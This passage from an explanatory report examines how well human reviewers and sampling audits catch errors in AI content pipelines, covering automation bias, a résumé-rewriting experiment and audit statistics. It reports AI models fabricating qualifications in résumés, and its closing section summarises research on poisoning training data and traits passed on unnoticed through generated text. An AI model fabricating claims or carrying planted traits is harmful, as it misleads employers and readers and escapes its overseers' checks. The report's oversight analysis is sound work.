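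Reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up. The organizations reported burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among their experts. When experts leave, junior colleagues who trust AI more and sign off faster may replace them. According to Naito, review becomes nominal in this situation while the reviewer stays accountable.

Managers controlled the volume of work and the headcount here, while reviewers were responsible for the content but lacked the time to review it properly. This is much closer to a moral crumple zone than anything at Ars Technica, although Tate and Yang do not report any reviewer being blamed for a published mistake. The harm they describe, exhaustion and resignations, came earlier. They recommend that organizations budget for review and value it, which no reviewer can do alone.

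### If nobody is named

Newsroom policies mostly put responsibility on individuals. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, requires human review of AI-assisted material and says journalists "remain fully responsible" for its accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* holds writers, editors, designers and producers directly responsible for what they publish. One newsroom leader told CJR that every journalist in their newsroom is responsible for every word they publish.

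Editors have a good reason for such rules. People are more likely to check a sentence if they expect to answer for it, and when the whole company shares that duty, the source may go unopened. Elish acknowledges a version of this problem in the Therac-25 case, where so many programmers and executives were involved that the responsibility of the key individuals was obscured. The "Heat Index" supplement got into print in a similar way.

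Leniency also affects people who were not involved. Jim Salter, a former Ars Technica writer quoted by a reader in the comments under Techdirt's report, considered the invented quotations an immediate firing offense and worried about the message to the site's other authors if nothing happened. A month later, a European journalist apologized for using AI to fabricate quotes. One of the people misquoted objected in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that there is "little accountability in blaming a chatbot". Blaming "the process" provides little more accountability if the people who designed it stay anonymous.

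Defenders of institutional responsibility can accept most of this. Green does not make the people who operate a system wholly immune either. The argument requires a named person higher up, such as an executive who approves the pipeline, including its volume, measured error rate and the minutes allowed per article, and who has the power to stop it. If the company only pays compensation out of general funds, the manager who set the reviewers' quota may never notice.

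Even if the publisher hired all 100 reviewers it needs, a very good reviewer who caught 80 percent of errors would still miss an error about every 12 or 13 working days. If the publisher dismissed people for missing an error, it would lose even its best reviewers within weeks. It could reasonably dismiss someone for signing off articles without opening the sources, but only if the schedule had left time to open them.

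## How many errors human reviewers catch

A catch rate of 80 percent may be optimistic. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, measured how many fabrications a human reviewer removed from 60 résumés rewritten by an AI model. The reviewer had a fixed checking order and a list of every true claim, but still left 41 percent of the fabrications in. Those résumés contained about seven fabrications each, so the reviewer nearly always had something to find. A reviewer at the publisher, where one article in fifty has an error, mostly reads articles without errors. Decades of research on people who supervise machines suggest that errors are harder to catch when they are rare.

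### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. It can lead editors to make errors of commission, such as approving a wrong date because the software supplied it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a missing denial because the AI reviewer didn't flag it.

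*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the main account of the problem, reviewed the experiments done up to then. It found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Complacency, a related failure to monitor a machine closely enough, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not cure it. Telling editors to read more carefully is therefore unlikely to help much, and neither is adding a second editor who sees the same draft, especially if both have other tasks, such as writing headlines.

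An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Having the image in front of them did not protect them from these errors. An editor checking a council's vote count against the minutes should do better, though, because rating a mammogram takes more judgment.

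Wrong suggestions were common in that experiment. Naito points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking the output of a more accurate machine can cost more. Naito also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. This could happen, for example, if a publisher paid reviewers a bonus for each error they found. A reviewer who reads 20 articles a day would come across 0.4 errors a day if one article in 50 were wrong, but only 0.1 if one in 200 were. The publisher would have to quadruple the bonus to make careful reading worth as much to the reviewer.

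Suppose the publisher's reviewers spend 500 hours a day on all 2,000 articles and catch 60 percent of the errors. They find 24 of the 40 and miss 16, spending about 21 hours per error found. Now suppose a better model makes only ten errors a day and the reviewers' catch rate drops to 30 percent. They find three and miss seven, spending about 167 hours per error found. Fewer than half as many errors reach readers, but the time spent on review is much harder to justify.

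### Text that looks finished

Language models could plausibly make automation bias worse because their writing sounds so confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this possibility but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Other research does show what mistakes people make with such text.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people judge answers from several chatbots over three rounds. The judges often conflated separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only cause.

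*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded what 36 people did and where they looked during programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without producing an error message. Participants were often highly confident while missing these silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. The first two groups were much like an editor who rereads a council report for sense but does not open the minutes.

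Confidence is therefore a poor sign that someone has reviewed a text well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a similar result from Perry and colleagues, in which participants who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. This fits the Wikipedia editor NicheSports's complaint that people overrate their own checking, but only a count could show that "almost no one" checks AI text properly.

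### Sixty résumés and one reviewer

Takano provides such a count, but for only one person. The experiment used a hiring pipeline that rewrites a résumé to suit a job advertisement, then writes interview questions and comments on the answers. An early fabrication can spread to later steps. For example, if the rewritten résumé includes a certificate the candidate never earned, the interviewer may ask about it.

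Takano wrote ten fictional résumés and paired each with two job advertisements. Every advertisement included a trap, a plausible requirement that the résumé did not meet. The pipeline ran three times on each of the 20 pairs under each of three conditions, for 180 runs in all:

- With an ordinary prompt and no review, the résumés averaged 6.80 fabrications each, and 58 of the 60 had at least one.
- With stricter instructions, which told the model not to add facts, upgrade qualifiers or paper over gaps, the average fell to 0.92. Half the résumés still had at least one.
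- With the ordinary prompt and a human checkpoint, the average fell from 6.88 before review to 2.82 after it. Forty-five of the 60 résumés still had at least one.

By this count, better instructions removed more fabrications than a human reviewer did, at almost no cost and without making the résumés noticeably less useful. The unreviewed résumés from the ordinary prompt matched the job advertisements slightly better, but partly because the model had added false qualifications that the employer wanted.

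The reviewer's results varied a great deal with the kind of fabrication.

| Fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity details, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Items from a list of things the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Altered claims, such as a grander role | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
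| New unsupported claims | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |
| All | 413 | 169 | 59.1% |

Invented names were easy to catch because the original résumés contained no names. A missing "basic" is much harder to notice because the sentence still makes sense without it. Takano describes the removal of every invented identity as a "categorical guarantee", which is too strong for six cases, since a reviewer who catches 80 percent of such errors would catch all six about a quarter of the time.

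The traps are more informative. Before review, 47 percent of the résumés implied that the candidate met the trap requirement. After review, only one of the 57 that Takano could score did, compared with three of 57 under the stricter instructions. This is probably because the last step on the reviewer's checklist was to go through the job requirements one by one. Other qualifications the model had made up, which no advertisement asked for, remained after review more often, but the stricter instructions eliminated them. People seem to be good at finding what a checklist tells them to look for, so a publisher's checklist might include "Does the source support every accusation?" rather than "Is the article accurate?"

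Takano was both the author and the only reviewer, so the results show what one motivated person did, and another reviewer might do much better or worse. Takano also disclosed three lapses at the 120 checkpoints: two approvals without any editing and one skipped review. Even someone testing the value of human review skipped one, so an editor with a queue could too. In another case, a résumé had no fabrications before the review but at least one after it.

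An AI model from a different company counted the fabrications. Takano checked 20 of its judgments and, after rechecking the disputed ones, found 18 correct. The model was least reliable on mild embellishments, which fall within the largest categories in the table. The résumés were also synthetic, and real ones are messier. A smaller test with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, found no invented identities, but 18 of 20 résumés still contained fabrications, an average of 4.65 each.

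Takano has not yet tested the stricter instructions and the human checkpoint together. The instructions leave 0.92 fabrications per résumé, and if the reviewer removed 54.5 percent of those, about 0.42 would remain. This assumes that a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in half the résumés stays as alert as one who finds seven mistakes in each. Takano also suggests that 86 percent fewer fabrications would mean 86 percent less work for the reviewer, but only the time spent on corrections would fall. The reviewer would still have to compare every line with the original, which is most of the job.

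### What hundreds of experiments found

The experiments on people working with AI that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in their self-updating analysis measured very different things, including speed, accuracy and creative quality. The analysis therefore converts each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with AI − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. J is a correction close to 1 except in small samples. A g of 1 means people working with AI scored one standard deviation better than the comparison group, and a negative g means they scored worse.

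People working with AI did better than people working alone, with an average g of 0.53 across 1,955 results (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, that is a difference of 5.3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70 percent of people working alone.

Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI working alone. In these, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size g = −0.35, range −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the gap to −0.20. The same researchers found a gap of −0.23 in a 2024 analysis, in which most of the AI systems were not generative.

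In a content pipeline, the AI has already written the article, and the publisher needs to know whether reviewed articles are better than unreviewed ones. This requires comparing people plus AI with AI alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a secondary comparison. Their −0.35 combines experiments in which the AI alone did better than the person alone with experiments in which the person did better, and only the first kind can show that people made the AI's results worse. Choosing the better of the two after seeing both scores also slightly overstates the better one's performance, but with 50 scores on each side this would account for at most about 0.08 of the gap.

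The 0.53 is no better as evidence for review, because somebody who copies an AI that is better at the task will outscore people working alone without adding anything. The gain was in fact larger where the AI alone was stronger than the person, and also where the AI explained its answers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research finding that explanations can make people rely on AI too much. Both can be true, because relying heavily on a system that is usually right raises the average score but lets its occasional errors through.

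Chance explains less than 10 percent of the variation between the experiments' results, so neither average is a good prediction for any particular newsroom.

### When the reviewer knows something the model doesn't

If a person and an AI model work on the same problem from the same material, the person can contribute only better judgment, more care or a tendency to make different mistakes. A person reviewing text may also have facts the model never had. For example, a reporter may have attended the council meeting that an article describes. A job candidate checking a rewritten résumé knows whether a certificate it lists is real, but may be tempted to leave a false one in.

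There is some evidence that human review is most useful where the model's knowledge is thinnest. Zhu, Wang and Zhang, in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), compared AI systems that did social science research with and without points where a person could stop the work. Takano reports that the system without this oversight produced critical failures in 72 percent of runs. Human oversight improved reliability most on a historical dataset that appears rarely in published research and follows unusual conventions, and less on better-known health data from recent years. Zhu and colleagues did not directly measure how familiar the model was with each dataset, and they say that their system does not make AI-assisted research fully reliable. If the pattern holds, a publisher should assign more reviewers to subjects the model is less familiar with, such as a town council, than to well-covered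 ones, such as Apple's quarterly results.

Dividing the work may also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, compared both with people alone (p = 0.005) and with whichever of people or AI did better alone (p = 0.031). The researchers treat this as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments separately without correcting for the number of tests, so a few results could reach p = 0.031 by chance, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

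Takano's results suggest a way to divide the work between software and people. The reviewer missed almost half of the dropped qualifiers, while the stricter instructions eliminated them, so software could handle those. People could concentrate on omissions, since the only planted errors that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed were deletions. A reporter who has covered a dispute for a year will notice when an article leaves out one side.

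### What a working checkpoint needs

Ghanem sets out conditions under which human review can work and a way to measure each. The conditions come from an argument about software security, not a trial, but most apply equally well to articles.

Reviewers should be able to do the task without the machine. Ghanem suggests scheduling unaided practice and measuring reviewers' competence by how many planted faults they find without help. At the publisher, reviewers could write council reports from the minutes one day a month, which would also help preserve the skills Bainbridge feared operators would lose.

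They also need enough time, which the publisher can check by comparing the median review time with the time a competent reviewer needs. The median can mislead, because a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on 11 articles and ten seconds on the other nine has a median of 20 minutes. Counting the reviews that were too short to be real is a better check. If the queue keeps growing and there is no money for more reviewers, Ghanem would check a sample instead of requiring approval of each item, so that approval doesn't become a formality.

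When deciding, the reviewer should have the evidence, its origin and any sign of the machine's uncertainty. An auditor can check past decisions to see whether any of these were missing. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch. A link to the line in the minutes that records the vote does this, while a paragraph justifying the model's answer that the vote was seven to two gives the reviewer more to take on trust. Takano recommends software that lines up each sentence with its source and highlights lost qualifiers.

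It is harder to have reviewers judge before they see the machine's verdict. The idea comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Ghanem would measure it by the share of decisions with a recorded prior judgment and by how often the person and the machine then disagree. This works for a mammogram, but an AI-written article is itself the machine's answer, so reviewers can't judge it without seeing that answer. The publisher could still hide the AI reviewer's verdict until the human reviewer has decided. For high-risk articles, it could also have the human reviewer write down the three or four main facts from the source before opening the draft. To test whether this helps, the publisher could adapt *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which planted errors in AI-written plans for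 writing tasks and asked people how ready the work was before and after prompting them to think again.

Ghanem also wants reviewers to be independent of the team that runs the system, and to have a tested way of stopping it.

### Planting errors

Seeding articles with errors is the most direct way to measure a catch rate. Someone other than the reviewer alters a finished article, for example by changing a vote count or deleting an official's denial, then records the change and puts the article in the queue. After the reviewer has decided, the software restores the correct version. This step needs its own safeguard, because if it fails, the publisher could print a planted libel.

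Without seeded errors, a manager has to rely on signs such as how often reviewers reject articles. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is right in the long run, but if one article in fifty contains an error, a run of approvals becomes suspicious only after about 200 articles, or ten working days. A perfect reviewer would approve that many in a row less than 2 percent of the time.

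Planting more errors also makes the estimated catch rate more precise. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50 to 69 percent. The publisher should also score each kind of error separately, since a reviewer like Takano's would score perfectly on invented names but be mediocre on dropped qualifiers.

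Planting errors may improve review as well as measure it. Ghanem reads Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence as showing that experts lost vigilance when automation was consistently right and regained it when its reliability varied. Planting one error in every 20 articles would give each of the publisher's reviewers an error to find every day instead of every two and a half days.

The main risk is that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A person who changes "seven to two" to "two to seven" may leave the rest of the article contradicting it, whereas a model that misunderstood the vote will have written a consistent article around its mistake. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

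coincident-failure ratio = share of the model's own errors missed / share of independently planted errors missed.

The ratio is the share of the model's own errors that a reviewer misses divided by the share of planted errors the reviewer misses, so a ratio of 1 means the reviewer does equally well on both. A reviewer who misses 20 percent of planted errors but 45 percent of the model's own has a ratio of 2.25, and a manager who looked only at the planted errors would badly overrate the human review. To calculate the ratio, someone has to recheck a sample of approved articles slowly enough to find the model's real mistakes. Takano avoided the problem with planted errors by measuring errors the model had made itself.

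### A test that could settle the argument

Ghanem predicts that the errors human reviewers miss will overlap more with those the AI reviewer misses if the humans see its verdict before recording their own. Ghanem says the prediction is wrong if the order has no measurable effect. A publisher could test this in a few weeks by showing the AI reviewer's verdict first for a random half of the articles.

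Ghanem's other prediction is that at high volume, checking a sample will catch more errors than having people approve every item. This is central to the dispute between those who want a person to read everything and those who prefer samples. The prediction would be wrong if the catch rate for item-by-item approval does not fall as volume rises.

That test is not quite fair to item-by-item review, which can find more errors than sampling even at a much lower catch rate. If ten reviewers read 200 of the 2,000 articles carefully, they will see about four of the 40 errors and, at a catch rate of 80 percent, find about three. If they skim all 2,000 in the same time, they need a catch rate of only 8 percent to find as many. Sampling can do better only if the errors it finds lead to repairs in the pipeline that prevent others.

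A better experiment would count the errors that reach readers. The publisher could split its articles at random between two identical copies of the pipeline, each with five reviewers. One team would skim every article, while the other would read a sample and have developers fix the causes of the errors it found. Independent checkers who did not know which team had handled each article would look for errors in the published text. The trial would have to run for several months because fixes take time to reduce errors, and the publisher would have to vary the number of articles to find the volume at which skimming stops working.

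The case for having people read every article, even hurriedly, would be strong if skimming still caught a third of the errors when volume doubled and repairs prevented few of them. If skimming caught almost nothing and the error rate found by the sampling team fell every month, the publisher would do better to stop asking for 2,000 approvals a day. It should also give some reviewers the full 15 minutes for every article about a named person. If those reviewers still missed half of the false accusations, hiring more of them would not make the articles safe to publish, and the publisher would have to drop the articles or send a reporter.

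## What a sample can and cannot show

A publisher that stops asking for 2,000 approvals a day still has to know how many of its articles are wrong. The usual way to find out is an audit, in which checkers compare a random sample of articles with their sources, taking as long as they need. Estimating the error rate from the sample takes little arithmetic, but it is easy to read too much into an audit that finds no errors.

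### When the checkers find nothing

Suppose the checkers read 300 articles and find no errors. The pipeline may still be making some that happened not to fall in the sample. If a share p of all articles is flawed, a randomly drawn article is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such articles are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably open:

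(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a sample of n articles contains no flawed ones, the publisher can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died.

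| Articles in a clean sample | Reading time at 15 minutes each | Error rate still possible | Flawed articles a day, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5 hours | 10% | 200 |
| 300 | 75 hours | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 750 hours | 0.1% | 2 |

The self-updating analysis of experiments on people working with AI used audits of 30 papers per stage. Even if an audit had found no errors, up to about one in ten decisions at that stage could still have been wrong.

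The limit is a worst case. For a best guess, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) suggests 2/(5n) for n clean articles. With 300 clean articles, that is 0.13 percent, or between two and three flawed articles a day.

A publisher that expects an error in one article out of fifty should expect six errors, on average, in a sample of 300, though finding six would be compatible with anything from 18 to 86 flawed articles a day. At the expected rate, a sample would contain no errors only about once in 430 audits, so checkers who report none have probably missed some.

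### What the checkers miss

Financial auditors distinguish sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for audit sampling, sampling risk is the chance that a sample differs from the whole. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong. For example, an auditor could examine every document and still not recognize a misstatement in one of them.

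If checkers catch a share d of the errors in front of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With d at one half, 300 clean articles are consistent with an error rate as high as 2 percent, or 40 flawed articles a day. The publisher started with that rate, so the 75-hour audit would have ruled out only higher rates. An audit result is hard to interpret without the checkers' catch rate, which the publisher can measure with seeded errors.

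### Rare errors that do serious harm

Suppose one article in 1,000 libels somebody. The publisher then prints two libels a day, but a sample of 300 articles has only a 26 percent chance of including one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). For a 95 percent chance, the checkers need about 3,000 articles. Ten reviewers with 50 hours a day between them would take 15 days to read those, while the publisher printed about 30 libels. On average, the sample would contain three of them, and the other 27 would stay online.

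Measuring the rate takes more reading than finding a single case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which concerns doctors who use AI models, recommends checking about 1,000 cases for a serious harm that occurs 1 percent of the time, so that evaluators can expect ten examples. It describes this as a minimum for detecting the harm and says a precise estimate would take more. By the same reasoning, the publisher would need to read 10,000 articles, which would take 2,500 hours, to measure its libel rate even roughly.

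*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When the sample size times the error rate is below about 1, no method can reliably detect a mismatch as large as the error rate. For 300 articles and a rate of one libel in 1,000, the product is 0.3. Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit.

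Software can do most of the reading. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest has AI models label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each kind of forbidden content. But when violations are rare, false alarms can swamp the result. If the labelling model recognizes a share r of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, then

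measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the publisher's AI checker recognizes 90 percent of libels and wrongly flags one sound article in 1,000. It would report 1.9 libels per 1,000 articles when there is really one, and more than half of the articles it flagged would be sound. The publisher can correct for this by turning the formula around:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

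People still have to estimate r and f by checking a random part of the same sample. Wang proves that calibration requires this step, because in the worst case a judge without access to the correct answers learns nothing from examining more outputs.

Sampling is mostly the wrong way to check for errors as harmful as libel. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and to sample only from the rest. The publisher would be doing the same by reading all 150 of its daily articles that accuse named people or give medical and safety advice.

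### Sampling by risk

Checkers can sample more of the remaining articles that are most likely to be wrong. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tried this on Buddhist scriptures in Pali, an ancient Indian language that few people can translate. Three AI models each translated 15,493 passages. Software ranked the 46,479 translations by risk, based on how unusual the Pali wording was, how much a translation differed from those of the other two models, and how much its meaning seemed to differ from the original. Metzger took the 500 riskiest translations and 500 from each of five lower-risk bands. A panel of three other AI models, which could consult a human translation, decided which of these contained a major error.

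| Risk band | Translations in band | Major errors among the 500 checked | Estimated major errors in band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top fifth | 8,796 | 4.6% | 405 |
| Second fifth | 9,296 | 3.4% | 316 |
| Third fifth | 9,296 | 1.4% | 130 |
| Fourth fifth | 9,296 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom fifth | 9,295 | 1.8% | 167 |

Of the 3,000 translations checked, 6.9 percent had a major error. That figure overstates the rate for the whole collection, because the sample included all of the riskiest 500 translations but only about one in 18 of the others. To estimate the overall rate, Metzger weighted each band by its real size. The last column adds up to 1,363 major errors among 46,479 translations, or 2.9 percent.

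The 500 articles that the software rated riskiest had by far the highest error rate but contained only a tenth of the errors. Reviewing the riskiest fifth would catch about 40 percent of the major errors, and more than a third were in the three fifths rated least risky. A publisher that checked only the articles its software rated as risky could easily miss most of its errors.

Three strong models produced a better ranking by scoring each translation without seeing the human one. The worst-scoring tenth of the sample contained 81.6 percent of its major errors. However, the same three models had also helped decide what counted as a major error, so any kinds of error they tend to miss would make this result look better than it is. The models' scores were still the best signal tested when Metzger personally judged 500 translations.

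The publisher could apply the same weighting to its three groups of articles. Suppose the reviewers find nine errors in the 150 high-risk articles, three in the 90 they sample from the middle 600, and none in the 30 they sample from the routine 1,250. That is 12 errors in 270 articles, or 4.4 percent. But each article sampled from the middle group stands for 6.7 articles, so its three errors count as 20. Adding the nine high-risk errors gives an estimate of 29 flawed articles for the day, or about 1.5 percent of all 2,000.

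The estimate is weakest for the routine articles, where the reviewers found no errors in a sample of 30. By the rule of three, up to about 125 of the 1,250 routine articles could still be flawed. A single error in that sample would have counted as 42 and raised the day's estimated total from 29 to 71.

Pinterest weights items individually instead of in bands. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, and each selected item then counts in inverse proportion to that chance. With the same number of labels, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations this way as when they selected by views alone. But relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominate it, much like the publisher's one routine error. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power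 made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

Weighting works only if every article has some chance of selection and the publisher records that chance. Gao and colleagues explain that PinSieve, Pinterest's filter for low-quality content, logs these probabilities so that engineers can estimate how many bad items it lets through.

A sample can mislead if its results are not weighted to match the full set of cases, as a test in Portugal shows. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an AI system that checked documents for about 80,000 home-energy grant applications. The test used 200 applications, spread evenly over the categories, and found 88 percent of the system's outputs accurate. But heating and cooling made up almost half of all applications and water efficiency about half of one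 percent, so the 88 percent figure is not an estimate for the whole program. Reweighting it would give only a rough estimate, because the published category shares add up to 110 percent.

### Errors that come in batches

A second problem with the Portuguese figure is that the 7,000 or so checked fields came from only 200 applications. If one blurry invoice makes the software misread ten fields, those ten errors share a single cause. The rule of three assumes independent draws, so a publisher learns much less from 300 sentences taken from ten articles than from 300 sentences taken from 300 articles.

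AI errors often cluster in this way. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) compared three language models on writing programs to solve combinatorial problems, and 12 problems accounted for 750 of the 837 wrong outputs of one kind.

At the publisher, a faulty data feed could have the same effect. Suppose it spoils 600 of the day's 2,000 articles on one day a month, and the pipeline makes no other errors. Over a 30-day month, the error rate is 1 percent. An audit of 300 articles from a single day will miss the problem 29 times out of 30. Drawing ten articles every day also gives 300 a month, but misses the problem only about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰).

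Spreading the sample out does not help if the checkers consult the same faulty feed, or if AI checkers make the same mistakes as the writing model. A larger sample does not always make the result more reliable either. At Pinterest, day-to-day swings in many categories came less from sampling than from ambiguous decisions and changes in the mix of topics. Dobi and colleagues found that they had to improve the labelling instructions and add human checks instead of just labelling more items.

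### When a model or a source changes

An audit applies only to the version of the pipeline that wrote the sampled articles. Suppose the checkers find no errors in 300 articles in March, and on 1 April a developer switches to a new model. If they read 30 articles from the new model and find no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is about 10 percent. Treating all 330 articles as one sample would wrongly put the limit at 0.9 percent. The publisher should therefore record which model, instructions and sources produced each article, and start counting again when any of them changes.

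Results can also go out of date if the material changes, even when the pipeline doesn't. Gao and colleagues replayed six months of Pinterest's data through different versions of their filter, letting the lower-scoring half of the items pass. A model that was never retrained let through 21.7 percent of the bad items on average, compared with 13.3 percent for one retrained monthly on a carefully chosen mix of old and new examples.

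Wang proposes that every audit expire after a period equal to the error the auditor can tolerate divided by the speed of drift. If a publisher wants to know its error rate to within one percentage point and the rate could drift by a quarter of a point a month, an audit stays valid for four months. Wang's own examples, which concern calibration, range from months for medical AI to hours for financial trading. A publisher will rarely know the speed of drift in advance, so checking a few articles every day is safer than doing one large audit a year.

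The labelling models can also drift when their developers update them, so Pinterest uses a fixed version where it can and regularly compares the labels with human judgments. Without that comparison, the pipeline could seem to have got worse when only the labelling had become stricter.

### Articles that never appeared

A sample of published articles cannot show which stories the pipeline missed. Every published article can be accurate even if the pipeline misses the most important story in town. The PCAOB gives an equivalent example from accounting. An auditor cannot find unrecorded sales by checking the recorded ones, and has to start with shipping documents and see whether each shipment has a matching recorded sale.

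A publisher could check whether the important items in council agendas, court lists and company filings led to articles. It could also sample the drafts that its software rejected. RuntimeWire rejected about 70,000 in 11 weeks, and some of them may have been better than what it published. But if a rule excludes a subject before drafting, there is no draft to sample, so the publisher needs both checks.

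### Ten stages at 95 percent

If ten stages are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, only about 60 percent of outputs get through without an error (0.95¹⁰). Lin and Yeh consider this figure too pessimistic for their medical pipeline, partly because the pipeline includes human corrections and ordinary code. They also argue that many errors do not spread, since a study that the software wrongly rejects is absent and does not corrupt the data from the others. That is a fair point about the data, but a missing study can still change the combined result, especially if the software keeps rejecting the same kind of study.

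The result also depends on the assumption that stages fail independently. With every stage right 95 percent of the time, the share of error-free outputs could range from 50 percent, if no two stages ever failed on the same output, to 95 percent, if they all failed on the same ones. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) observes that when a model misreads an instruction early on, everything that depends on it tends to fail together. If 95 percent is each stage's accuracy over all outputs, this makes a fully correct output more likely than the formula implies, because the errors are concentrated in fewer outputs, although the paper suggests it could also make one less likely.

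A similar dispute concerns the length of a single answer. If a model has a 1 percent chance of error on each word fragment it writes, a text of 100 fragments is free of errors only 37 percent of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors concentrate in a few key places, that most other fragments are nearly certain, and that models often correct themselves later in the text. The same may be true of pipelines. If two stages are right 95 percent of the time and the other eight are almost always right, 90 percent of outputs have no errors.

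Long chains can also work if something corrects errors along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is an example where even one uncorrected error per thousand steps would have made success practically impossible. According to the paper, it matters how finely error correction is applied. At the publisher, a check after each of the ten stages that fixed four out of five errors would cut the error rate per stage from 5 percent to 1 percent and raise the share of error-free outputs from 60 to 90 percent.

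Audits of separate stages are easy to combine wrongly. If checkers find no errors in 30 items at each of ten stages, the error rate at every stage could still be 10 percent by the rule of three. Multiplying the ten worst cases suggests that as few as 35 percent of outputs may be sound. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining limits this way compounds their pessimism, and the effect is large here because ten stages that each failed a tenth of the time would almost never all produce clean samples. If the stages fail independently, the 300 checks together support the conclusion that at least about 90 percent of outputs are sound, the same conclusion that 30 clean finished articles would support. Measuring the overall error rate therefore takes fewer checks if checkers examine finished articles, while checks at each stage help developers find what to repair.

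### Text written to train models

Sampling is least effective for the largest collections of text. Suppose a developer plans to train a model on ten million documents, 250 of which are harmful. A sample of 3,000 has about a 7 percent chance of containing at least one of them. If the sample is clean, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 10,000 harmful documents in the full collection. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 250, people would have to read about 120,000 documents. At a minute each, that would take one person about a year of full-time work.

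Davies and Gal report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that a small, fixed number of harmful documents can affect a model whatever its size. A developer therefore cannot treat a very low share of harmful documents as proof that the training text is safe, even though ordinary mistakes in 250 documents out of ten million would hardly matter.

Sampling by risk can help if software has at least rough criteria for what to look for. If the software placed all 250 documents in the riskiest 1 percent, a sample of 3,000 from those 100,000 would contain seven or eight of them on average. Sampling by risk would not help with a problem that leaves no visible sign in the text. Harmless-looking text can pass on traits of the model that wrote it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). A person could read all ten million documents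 without noticing such a trait, so developers have to look for it in the trained model.

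## What goes wrong when a pipeline updates itself

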